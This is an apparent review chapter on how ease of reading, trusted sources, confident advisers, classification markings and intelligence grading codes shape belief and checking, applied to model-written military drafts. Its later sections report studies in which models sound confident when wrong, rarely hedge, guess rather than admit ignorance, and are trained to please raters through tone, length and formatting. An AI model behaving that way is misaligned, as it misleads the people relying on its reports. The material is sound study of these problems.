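Dual-route theories predict that ease of reading should matter less to people who are both motivated and able to think carefully. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement In and Out of a Deep Processing Context*, tested this at the moment of judgment. They told half of their students to answer by intuition and half to answer carefully. All the students first memorised a string of characters. Some wrote it down at once, so they no longer had to remember it, while others had to keep it in memory until they had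 finished.

In the first experiment, 113 students rated the truth of repeated and new statements on a seven-point scale. Repetition raised the rating by 1.45 points across all groups, and by 1.03 points among students who had both the motivation and the capacity to judge carefully. The other three groups did not differ reliably from one another, so lacking either motivation or capacity was enough to produce the full effect. Even the students who had both called 71% of repeated statements true, compared with 46% of new ones.

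In the second experiment, 62 students judged the truth of statements shown in high or low colour contrast, and contrast had no overall effect. The careful students who were not under mental load rated the legible statements as slightly less true than the faint ones. Garcia-Marques and colleagues think that these students noticed the colours, suspected a bias and overcorrected. These students spent an average of 10.6 seconds on each statement, compared with 5 to 9 seconds in the other groups.

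An officer who reads an order late at night with other tasks in mind is like the burdened students. An officer with time to concentrate might ignore the neat print entirely but would probably still find a claim somewhat more believable because it was familiar. The careful students judged differently but had nothing to check their judgments against. Garcia-Marques and colleagues could not say whether these students were more often right, because the procedure did not record which statements were true.

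### Ease compared with what came before

Experiments support Schwarz's point that people respond to changes in ease. In 2008 Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke showed people statements in high or low contrast after a series of others in the same or the opposite contrast. The easier-to-read statements seemed truer only when the contrast had just changed. The following year Dechêne and colleagues found something similar for repetition. Repeated statements seemed truer when the list also included new ones, but not when every statement in it was repeated.

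People can also judge how easy something is to read against how easy they expected it to be. Whittlesea and Williams had people read words and made-up strings aloud and say which they had seen earlier. People falsely remembered strings like "phrawg", which looks like nonsense but sounds like a real word, more often than ordinary words. They read the ordinary words faster, but strings like "phrawg" were easier to read than their spelling had led people to expect.

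According to the *relative fluency* account, a change in fluency is worth noticing because it may mean that something in the environment has changed. The account would also explain why Dechêne's meta-analysis found a larger effect when repeated statements were compared with new ones than when the same statements were compared before and after repetition. Part of the gap would come from new statements seeming less true beside familiar ones.

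The evidence is now weaker. Aktepe and Heck designed their 2025 studies to test the 2008 result and varied how many statements came before the change in contrast. The change made no difference to judged truth. In research on memory, Lanska, Olds and Westerman found similar effects whether each person saw both easy and hard items or only one kind, as *Everything's Relative?* reports. Constant ease therefore seems to be enough for some judgments. Ease is also hard to test without any comparison, because a reader who sees only faint grey type still knows what normal print looks like.

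### A document that is polished throughout

If relative fluency affects belief, no sentence in a draft written entirely by a model would gain an advantage over the others, because all of them read equally well. The line with the 0515 arrival would be no more convincing than the correct lines around it. Readers could still find the whole document more believable if it read better than they expected.

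Mixed documents would be a greater concern. If three staff sections write their own rough paragraphs and a fourth pastes in a model's, the fourth paragraph will be much easier to read than the clumsy text before it. The 2008 experiment suggests that this contrast would make readers believe that paragraph most, though its polish would be no evidence of whether the section had done the work. An editor who runs the whole order through a model removes this advantage, but also any awkwardness that helped readers spot the weaker paragraphs.

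If Schwarz is right that people look harder when something feels wrong, a fluent draft could reduce checking more by removing awkward sentences than by making its claims more believable. Nobody has tested this directly with colour contrast or repetition, and the closest experiments used hard-to-read print.

### Hard-to-read type and noticing errors

The Moses question described earlier comes from *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008). Each of the 32 students in the experiment answered it and an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives.

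| | Easy type | Hard type |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the Moses question was faulty | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Answered "Switzerland" to the ordinary question | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Average of the two | 47% | 47% |

Hard-to-read type improved answers to the faulty question and worsened answers to the sound one by almost the same amount. Song and Schwarz expected this, arguing that people who find a text difficult have less confidence in the first answer that comes to mind, which helps only if that answer is wrong. In a second experiment, 60 students answered the question about Switzerland and one about what swallowed Joshua (the Bible says Jonah). The rates for the two questions averaged 43% with easy type and 45% with hard type. The groups in the first experiment were so small that one student's answer changed a percentage by six or seven points.

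These students could not look anything up, so doubt could lead them to abandon a right answer. An officer who doubts a correct arrival time and recalculates it loses four minutes, by the earlier figures, but still has the correct time. General doubt is therefore more useful to a reader who can check than to one who can only guess. It would still waste effort, because the reader would check sound claims as readily as faulty ones.

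Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people solved reasoning problems, including mathematical puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, more accurately when the font was hard to read. If so, awkward type would improve thinking as well as increase doubt. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* reports that other researchers soon had trouble repeating the result. It also argues that counting correct answers cannot fully show whether people got better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or became more or less willing to accept any argument.

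In 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment on the mathematical puzzles with 16 attempts to repeat it. They found that hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the share of problems they solved. This is strong evidence against making text hard to read to improve people's reasoning. Meyer and colleagues did not test whether hard-to-read type helps people notice a wrong name in a question. But Song and Schwarz had cited Alter's finding as evidence for their own explanation, and that finding now gives it little support.

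Novemsky and colleagues measured what people did rather than what they believed. They described two cordless phones and let people choose one or put off the decision. With an easy font 17% put it off, and with a hard font 41% did. When the experimenters mentioned that the font might make the description difficult to read, the figure for the hard font fell to 16%. Putting off a choice leaves time for checking, though it is not itself checking. The result also suggests that clumsy formatting is a limited safeguard, since readers who know why a page is hard to read may stop treating the difficulty as a warning.

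### What the designs leave out

The typical participant judged isolated trivia, half of it false, with nothing at stake. About half of the studies in the TED database used student samples. Researchers choose statements that few people know to be true or false, because knowledge would otherwise hide the effect of ease. By contrast, a logistics officer reading a convoy's timings knows roughly how fast trucks travel, expects most of the draft to be right and may be held responsible for mistakes. These differences may matter less than they seem, since knowledge and incentives have not removed the effect of repetition in experiments. But no experiment described here used serving officers or intelligence analysts reading the kind of document they use at work.

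Participants also had no source to open, so the closest measure of scrutiny is how long they took to answer. In Silva and colleagues' second experiment, people took 3.7 seconds to judge repeated statements and 4.4 seconds to judge new ones. They may have examined the repeated statements less, or needed less time to read them.

Guessing how these effects on belief would change checking requires an added assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer's belief in a draft's claims follows a bell curve, and that the officer checks every claim in the lower half. If polish raised belief in every claim by 0.13 standard deviations, the size of the original colour effect, and the officer kept the same cut-off, the share of claims checked would fall from 50% to 45%. With an increase of 0.37 standard deviations, the corrected figure for repetition, it would fall to 36%. The estimate does not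 hold if the officer checks by rule, checks the claims that would do most damage if wrong, or has no time to check.

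## Experiments on trusted sources, confident advisers and official markings

Most experiments on ease of reading asked people to judge statements with no named source, but staff documents always name theirs. An order names the headquarters that issued it, and an intelligence report carries an agency's name, a classification and often a grade for each source. A model's draft gets all of these when an officer pastes it into the unit's template, whether or not anyone at that headquarters has reviewed it.

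### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. The students first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which asked about four topical disputes and how far they trusted a long list of writers and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer handed out booklets with one article on each dispute, each ending with the name of its supposed author or publication. Every booklet had two names that most students trusted and two that few did. For example, 94% trusted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and 1% trusted the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

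The students answered the opinion questions again straight after reading. The main analysis covers 244 article readings by the 61 students who attended every session. The table shows the share of students who moved towards the article's position, minus the share who moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without prescription | Medical journal | 22.6% | Mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
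| Feasibility of atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | Government planning bulletin | 22.9% | Right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
| Future of cinemas | *Fortune* | 12.9% | Film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All topics | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The result for cinemas went the other way, but with about 30 students in each group the gap amounts to a single student.

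The names had no reliable effect on how much the students learned. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one. An officer who can recite an order may therefore still have accepted it because of its heading. Hovland and Weiss had no unsigned articles for comparison, so they could not tell whether the trusted names had increased belief or the distrusted ones had reduced it. An official heading might only remove a reason for suspicion.

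Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which left the two at about 12% and 14%. Psychologists call the delayed rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss attribute it to people remembering an article's content but becoming less likely to connect it with the source that made them reject it. Later reviews found the effect most reliable when people learn the reason for doubt after reading the message, and the booklets put the sources' names after the articles. The effect of a note at the foot of a draft saying that a chatbot wrote it might fade in the same way, while the reader still remembers the claim.

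### When the source outweighs the argument

In 1981, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested whether the quality of an argument or its source does more to persuade people. They told students that their university might introduce a comprehensive final exam, and gave them strong or weak arguments for it. They attributed the arguments either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Students who thought the exam might start the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Those who thought it was ten years away, and so would not affect them, responded mainly to the source.

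Because orders affect the people who read them, this result is reassuring, but only when the arguments are clearly good or clearly bad. In 1994 Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran had students read a description of a new answering machine, attributed to either a respected consumer magazine or a discount store. When the decision seemed important and the evidence was mixed, students thought hard about the description, but the source still influenced how they judged it. Intelligence evidence is usually mixed, so a careful analyst might read an ambiguous intercept more generously because a respected agency had issued the report, and believe they were just reading carefully.

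One meta-analysis of experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message found that a lack of time or motivation increased the influence of a credible source only among people with no prior attitude to the subject. This may apply to officers checking a draft, since few have a prior view about when a particular battalion will reach Assembly Area OAK.

Research on social media points in the same direction. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, a meta-analysis, describes source credibility as one of the most robust predictors of whether people find online content credible, while approval from other users may matter less. An experiment, *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, is closer to the question of checking because it treats signs of expertise as a way to save effort. People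 chose between sources described by four features: the author's expertise, other people's ratings, pictures and length. When the options differed in expertise, people picked the expert source 45.7% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 42% who picked the well-rated source when ratings differed. Choosing between sources faster is also different from deciding not to open one.

### Confident advisers

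People often prefer an adviser who sounds sure, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone had people compare two imaginary financial advisers who forecast whether shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme than the results justified, and to believe that he knew more and had been right more often.

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate, and letting them revise their own:

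weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate towards an adviser's. If an officer expects a road move to take 2 hours, hears "3 hours" from an adviser and settles on 2.3, the weight is 0.3. Ignoring the adviser would score 0, and adopting the advice outright would score 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Of the features they examined, only information suggesting that the advice was good independently predicted how much weight people gave it. Relying on such information is sensible if it is sound, but Price and Stone's participants treated confidence as a sign of good advice when it was misleading.

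The advantage of sounding sure can disappear once people see a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in 2007 with witnesses in an imaginary trial. Mock jurors found confident witnesses more persuasive until they learned that the witness had got a detail wrong. An error did more damage to witnesses who had been sure of it than to those who had expressed doubt, and afterwards the less confident witness could seem more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people care about calibration, the match between how sure someone is and how often that person is right. When people don't know how well calibrated someone is, they assume that the person's confidence is justified.

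In experiments that Tenney and other colleagues published in 2019, some people stated their confidence in words and others showed it by their manner. Both kinds of overconfidence impressed observers at first. After observers learned how badly these people had performed, they thought less of those who had stated their confidence than of cautious people, but those who had shown it only by their manner kept their advantage. One likely reason is that a confident manner contains no definite claim that later results can contradict.

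Official formatting may similarly keep a reader's trust after an error. If a model writes "the battalion will certainly arrive at 0515" and the battalion is late, that statement is shown to be wrong. Neat numbering and correct headings suggest competence but contain no statement to disprove, so a reader who catches the wrong time might still trust the format. Tenney and colleagues studied people's voices and gestures, and nobody has yet run the same test on document layouts.

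Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) measured something close to checking. When people received free feedback on advisers' accuracy, confident advisers who were wrong lost credibility, as Tenney's work would predict. When feedback was unavailable or cost money, people followed the confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interest people had in buying data on that adviser's past performance, so they were less likely to see evidence that the confidence was misplaced.

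Most headquarters resemble the second situation. Officers would have to keep a record of a planner's times to learn whether they are usually right, and few have time to do that. But people in the experiment could buy an adviser's track record, whereas an officer with an order can recalculate the times in it. Like polish, confidence can be a reasonable guide to what to check as long as it tracks accuracy, but a model's confident wording may not.

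Unhedged, exact wording can have a similar effect without any adviser. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* reports that Chinese readers were more likely to reject false claims that had vague sources or imprecise numbers. They were therefore less likely to reject false claims with definite sources or exact figures, both of which a model can invent. The task asked readers whether each claim was true, which may have made them more alert to vagueness than they would be when reading for another purpose.

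### Secrecy as a sign of quality

In the United States, a document's classification level reflects how much damage its disclosure could do to national security, not whether its contents are correct. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested whether people nevertheless treat secrecy as a sign of quality.

In the first experiment by Travers and colleagues, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. The second used documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. People judged the same documents to be of higher quality when the experimenters described them as secret. In the third, people again rated a National Security Council document more highly when it was secret, and they also thought better of other people's decisions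 based on secret information. Because the text stayed the same, the difference must have come from the label. Travers and colleagues wrote in The New York Times that people inflate the value of secret information "simply because it is secret".

A reader of the intelligence blog Sources and Methods (2013) questioned that conclusion in a comment signed Dick Heuer, as colleagues called Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote a standard book on analysts' errors. He objected to the word "heuristic", which he took to mean something that makes people wrong much more often than right, and asked for the evidence. Most psychologists use the word more loosely, for any rule of thumb, including one that usually works. But he had a point, because these experiments measure whether people give credit for secrecy, not how much credit it deserves. Agencies spend a great deal of money obtaining information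 that their opponents want to hide, and some of it is better than anything in the newspapers. If so, secrecy has some cue validity when an agency applies the label to what it has collected, but none when somebody types the marking at the top of an invented report.

Partial secrecy can also reassure people. *Unnamed but Reassuring (2024)* describes two survey experiments about military action, both using nationally representative samples. It argues that information from unnamed officials can increase public support for using force, because people infer from it that the policy is succeeding.

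Classification can also reduce checking by restricting access to sources, even when it does not change what anyone believes. A reader can usually try to compare a newspaper report with its source. If the source is an intercept in a restricted compartment, the reader may lack the clearance to open it or may not know whom to ask. Even an analyst with strong doubts would then forward the claim unchecked. Travers and colleagues measured judgments of quality, so their results do not bear on this effect.

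A NATO study tested 44 British and American intelligence analysts on information labelled with 72 combinations of source reliability, credibility and classification. The researchers predicted that classification would make no difference, presumably because analysts know what the markings mean, but it had a small effect. The result comes from presentation slides, so it deserves less weight than a published experiment. If it holds, professional training reduces the influence of an irrelevant marking but does not remove it.

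### A letter for the source, a number for the information

The reliability and credibility ratings in the NATO study come from the *Admiralty Code*, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. NATO and many other organisations still use it to grade raw intelligence, such as an informant's message. An assessor gives the source a letter and the information a number.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
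|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | reliability cannot be judged | 6 | truth cannot be judged |

The assessor is supposed to judge the source and the information separately. A report from an informant with a long record of accuracy would be rated A5 if it contradicted everything else known about a target. A proven liar's report could be rated E1 if independent sources confirmed it. The letter mostly summarises the source's past, while the number should reflect a comparison with other information, so assigning a number implies that somebody has done some checking.

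Assessors often fill in the code by habit. In a 1968 U.S. Army exercise, 87% of reports carried matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 72% of all reports were B2. Some pairs would have matched by chance because B and 2 were so common, but if assessors had chosen letters and numbers independently, in the same overall proportions, at most about 66% could be expected to match. The extra matches could have arisen because reliable sources send more accurate information, or because assessors took a short cut. A 1978 study supports the second explanation. It suggested that assessors may use the source's reliability as a cue to the credibility of the information, but not the other way round (as reported in Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025, *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*).

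A reader who treats the letter and the number as separate pieces of evidence can be much too confident. Suppose half of all reports are true, and a B is three times as common on true reports as on false ones. Seeing a B then raises the chance that a report is true from 50% to 75%. If a 2 is also three times as common on true reports, and the assessor checked the information separately, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If the assessor chose the 2 just to match the B, the chance stays at 75%.

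That difference could determine whether anyone checks the report. With the figures in the earlier example, a four-minute check was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 13.3%. A reader who believes the number reflects a separate check puts the chance of error at 10% and skips the check, even though the true chance is 25% and the check would be worthwhile.

A language model could make the habit worse. If most of the graded reports in its training text or in a unit's files are rated B2, the model will most likely write B2 after a new report, even if nobody has assessed the source. That rating would look the same as one given by a careful assessor or a bored one.

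### How analysts read the code

Kelly and colleagues studied the people who receive these grades. Managers at Canadian and British agencies sent an online experiment to their staff, and 74 analysts took part, 52 of them Canadian. The experimenters told the analysts they would be judging Top Secret information, then showed them six codes, one at a time, with no report attached. The analysts used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The experimenters then repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public, only 13% of whom had met the scales before, compared with 62% of the analysts.

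Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating, among both analysts and the public. A good number helped more when the source was reliable. Three comparisons set a code with a better letter against one with a better number. The number describes the information itself, so it should matter more to a judgment of accuracy. Analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5, but the difference was small (d = 0.27), and they showed no such preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The public showed no such preference in any of the three comparisons.

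When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts favoured the code with the better source in all three comparisons, and the public did so in two. Changing "accurate" to "trustworthy" was therefore enough to make the analysts give more weight to who had supplied a claim than to whether anything else supported it, even though the question was about the information and not the source. A headquarters that asks reviewers whether a draft is trustworthy may get their opinion of the section that sent it rather than of the draft itself.

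Ratings of accuracy were also the only ones that consistently predicted whether analysts would use the information. This suggests that believing a report affects whether analysts use it, but the experiment gave them no option to seek confirmation first. An analyst might use an A5 report only after making a phone call to check it, and the slider would not have recorded the call. Omitting the reports isolated the effect of the markings but made the task unlike real work, where an analyst could see whether a claim made sense.

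Readers also interpret the same code differently on different occasions. In a 1975 study that Kelly and colleagues describe, the psychologist Michael Samet gave U.S. Army captains two tasks. In the first, they saw reports with different codes about two camps and chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. In the second, they assigned a probability to each code. A captain who found an A3 report more convincing than a C1 report in the first task should have given A3 the higher probability in the second. In a third of cases, the captain's answers contradicted each other or the captain gave both codes the same probability. The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

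In 2023 David Mandel and colleagues reported that analysts judged codes more consistently when the letter and number matched. Kelly's team, which included Mandel, now doubts this. Analysts tend to rate matching codes like A1 and E5 near the ends of the scale, where the 2023 scoring method generally recorded smaller errors. When the team used a method that slightly penalised extreme ratings, analysts were least consistent on matching codes. The team's reanalysis of the 2023 data showed a similar pattern, with the smallest errors for codes that partly matched. The evidence does not show that matching codes are easier to judge, though they may still look more settled than they are.

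A source rated B in March may turn out to be a fabricator in June, so it also matters how analysts respond when a grade changes. In two studies, analysts received new information about how reliable their sources were. The first study used a few pieces of intelligence and sources that were either reliable or not, while the second used more sources, graded on a five-point scale. Comparing the two suggests that analysts are less likely to revise a judgment substantially when they have a lot of material to work through, but the studies differed in more than volume, so the cause is uncertain. If volume is the cause, a correction would have the least effect in the headquarters that receive the most reports, and models that draft quickly will increase the number of reports.

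### Scoring reports against the official standards

Agencies could try to get past surface impressions by giving reviewers a detailed list of what good analysis contains. The American tradecraft standards are such a list, and researchers have tested whether people can apply it consistently. Fifteen raters used a scoring guide based on the standards to assess the reasoning in 64 analytic reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. The raters had trained beforehand and practised applying the guide consistently.

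Individual raters still agreed poorly, so a report's score depended heavily on who had read it. Averaging several raters' scores gave good to excellent reliability, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. They expected real intelligence problems to be harder to score than their invented ones.

Averaging helps because one rater's quirks tend to cancel out another's. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

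*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

If *r* were 0.4, for illustration, three raters would reach 0.67 and fifteen would reach 0.91.

The formula covers only how far the scores would repeat with different raters. If every rater gave extra points for a smooth summary or a tidy list of alternative explanations, their average would be very reliable but would still reward presentation. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the scores with something outside the reports, such as whether the conclusions proved correct, or plant errors in well-presented reports and see whether the scores fell.

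A draft can appear to meet most of the standards without being accurate. One that cites an invented intercept could therefore score well with three trained reviewers, unless one of them looked for the intercept.

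## Measurements of how far model wording tracks accuracy

Researchers test whether a model's tone is a valid cue in two ways. Some compare its wording with whether its answers are correct, which is what a staff officer wants to know. Others compare the wording with the model's internal certainty, an estimate of how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives. A model can be certain and wrong, so even wording that matched its certainty perfectly would sometimes mislead.

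### How researchers measure tone and certainty

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, measured both tone and certainty. To measure tone, they had human coders score how assertive 800 texts sounded, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to reproduce the coders' scores. To measure certainty, they had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. They then adjusted the uncertainty scores using statements with known answers.

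The rank correlation between tone and certainty was 0.3, where 1 would mean that the more certain explanation always sounded more assertive and 0 that the two were unrelated. In the same study, the correlation was only about 0.06 for a set that included versions GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more or less assertive. This is unsurprising, because the rewriting changed the tone but not the certainty. The lower figure shows how easily a model's tone can change, but 0.3 is the better guide to how GPT-4 wrote without such rewriting.

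When 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of the rewritten explanations, their ratings correlated fairly well with the software's scores (0.59) but hardly at all with the model's certainty (0.15).

### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with publicly available weights, including two non-reasoning models for comparison. Another model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The team estimated the tested model's certainty in three ways: from token probabilities, from internal activations, and by having the model continue from the same point ten times and counting how many continuations agreed with the original step.

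Across whole chains of reasoning, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with certainty estimated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with certainty estimated from repeated continuations. The table gives accuracy, which is easier to interpret, for one of the models, QwQ-32B.

| Test | Accuracy | Decisiveness of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87% | 0.75 |
| Legal reasoning | 82% | 0.62 |
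| Multi-step reasoning | 65% | 0.54 |
| Graduate-level science | 47% | 0.68 |
| Expert questions in many fields | 11% | 0.55 |

The model sounded as sure of itself on a test where it got 11% of the answers right as on one where it got 65% right. These results are averages over whole tests, so they don't show whether its tone differed between right and wrong answers to similar questions. The measurements of tone also come from the model's reasoning steps, which an officer who receives only the finished order doesn't see.

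Training a model to reason can change its tone without lowering its certainty. After such training, a small Llama model's answers contained more self-questioning and correction, and its decisiveness on science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but its certainty, estimated from its activations, rose slightly. Gani and colleagues also prompted reasoning models to match their words to their confidence. The prompts improved accuracy but barely changed how closely wording matched confidence.

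*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges consistently, even if in their own way. For each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely that", Liu and Cohan averaged the model's certainty in the sentences that contained it. The averages were close together, with a standard deviation of 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The phrases also changed meaning between tasks. Predictions of GPT-5's certainty in new sentences, based on its averages, were off by 0.11 on the same task and 0.26 on a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

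Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order, but for several, much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. This is a problem for intelligence drafts, where "likely" and "very likely" stand for different bands of probability, because a model might choose between them without any consistent difference in certainty. However, Liu and Cohan let the models choose their own phrases and did not test the official scale.

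It is unclear whether models' tone has matched their certainty more closely since 2024, because the later studies used different models, tasks and estimates of certainty. Newer models are more accurate on many tasks, so they make fewer confident errors, even if each error sounds as sure as before.

### Whether hedges mark wrong answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent test, compares hedges with correctness. It put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models. Each question had a complete version and one that left out what it was about. For example, one version asked which tribe Geronimo led, and the other asked only about "this chief".

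The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time and an unhedged one 40% of the time, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Given one wrong and one right answer picked at random, someone guessing from the wording which was wrong would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the 20% error rate in the earlier example of staff drafts, an unhedged answer would still have about a 17.5% chance of being wrong, and a four-minute check would still be worthwhile.

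When a question was incomplete, the models answered about two-thirds of the time and otherwise asked for clarification or declined. Their error rate rose from 39% on complete questions to 52% on incomplete ones, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often in both cases. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption about it. A planner who forgets to give a unit's starting point might therefore get an order that looks complete but uses a starting point the model chose. The models were instructed to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models.

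Hedges can be more informative in a system designed to produce them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that separates claims based on the model's own knowledge from claims its documents support. With a Qwen model, claims worded as confident were right 79.9% of the time, those worded as likely 41.7%, and those worded as unsure 28.3%. The order was the same with a Llama model. But the Qwen model used no such wording in 67% of its answers, and those were right 58.7% of the time.

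Human writers may not hedge accurately either, but they seem to hedge more. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that human advisers in a persuasion experiment used hedging terms about 40% more often than language models.

### How training on ratings can reward tone

Part of the explanation may lie in how developers train models after the first stage of predicting text. In the standard method:

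1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

The reward model usually turns the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the probability that people will prefer A:

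P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)])

Raters can notice a confident tone immediately but may need several minutes to check a fact. Suppose, for illustration, that they choose a confident answer over an equally accurate hedged one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices will learn to score the confident answer about 0.41 higher. If raters seldom look anything up, they might choose a true answer over an equally confident false one only 55% of the time, which gives the true answer a score about 0.20 higher. If the two effects add up, a confident false answer will score about 0.2 higher than a hedged true one, and a language model trained on these scores will gain more by removing its hedges than by getting the fact right.

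An early study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), found signs of this bias in raters. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. Paid online raters marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers, serving as "experts", carefully marked a subset themselves. The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. The raters thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter.

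This study tests checking more directly than most experiments on belief do, because the raters' task was to find errors. It doesn't show whether the raters missed errors because they looked up fewer facts or because they believed what they read. The researchers had also designed the study, so they were not neutral judges.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores that other raters gave the answers, though good answers may simply have seemed more assertive. In a separate set of ratings, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, trained with human feedback as described above, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They called this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

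Automatic scoring can also encourage guessing. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests which count only right answers reward a model for always guessing instead of answering "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, so "I don't know" would score higher.

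### Length, lists and bold type

Later research has concentrated on features that are easy to count. According to research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are slightly overrepresented among the winners in human preference data, and training greatly amplifies this bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds lists, jargon and flattery to the features that reward models may overvalue, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. A description of the French government's public site for comparing models, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting, but it does not measure how many do.

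Developers have tried to correct the bias by balancing the lengths of the answers in their data or having the reward model score length separately. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that both methods weakened the link between length and reward. But they also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences, and more than doubled the models' failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Some corrections go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured padded answers to school mathematics questions, while the best recent models could penalise padded answers even when they were correct.

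Researchers now also test reward models on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses tests that cover assertiveness and appeals to authority as well as length and formatting. Developers therefore know about these biases, and a reward model from 2023 is a poor guide to a current one. There is less evidence on whether correcting these biases has made models' tone a better indicator of accuracy.

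Training models against a checklist may not solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes one such method in which 90.2% of the weight was on criteria for whether something was present, and longer answers met more of them. Several of the American tradecraft standards are also criteria for whether something is present. A model trained to meet them could learn to add a paragraph on alternative explanations even when they aren't worth considering.

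### Reports that pass through several summaries

A company reports to a battalion, the battalion to a brigade and the brigade to a division, and each headquarters shortens what it receives. If each uses a model to do so, the division commander reads the company's report after models have summarized it three times.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied an extreme version of this process in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction. After 100 passes, the model rewrote the text for a human reader.

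One of the texts was an invented 195-word news article about a library renovation, in which the researchers tracked 26 details. By the end it had shrunk to about 50 words and 8.8 details on average, with most of the loss in the first 20 rewrites. The city's name always survived. Half of the hedges disappeared the first time the model rewrote the article, and quotations and percentages also disappeared quickly. If hedges kept disappearing at that rate, only one in eight would remain after three headquarters had each used the model to rewrite a text once. But the article contained only two hedges, so the rate might be different for other texts.

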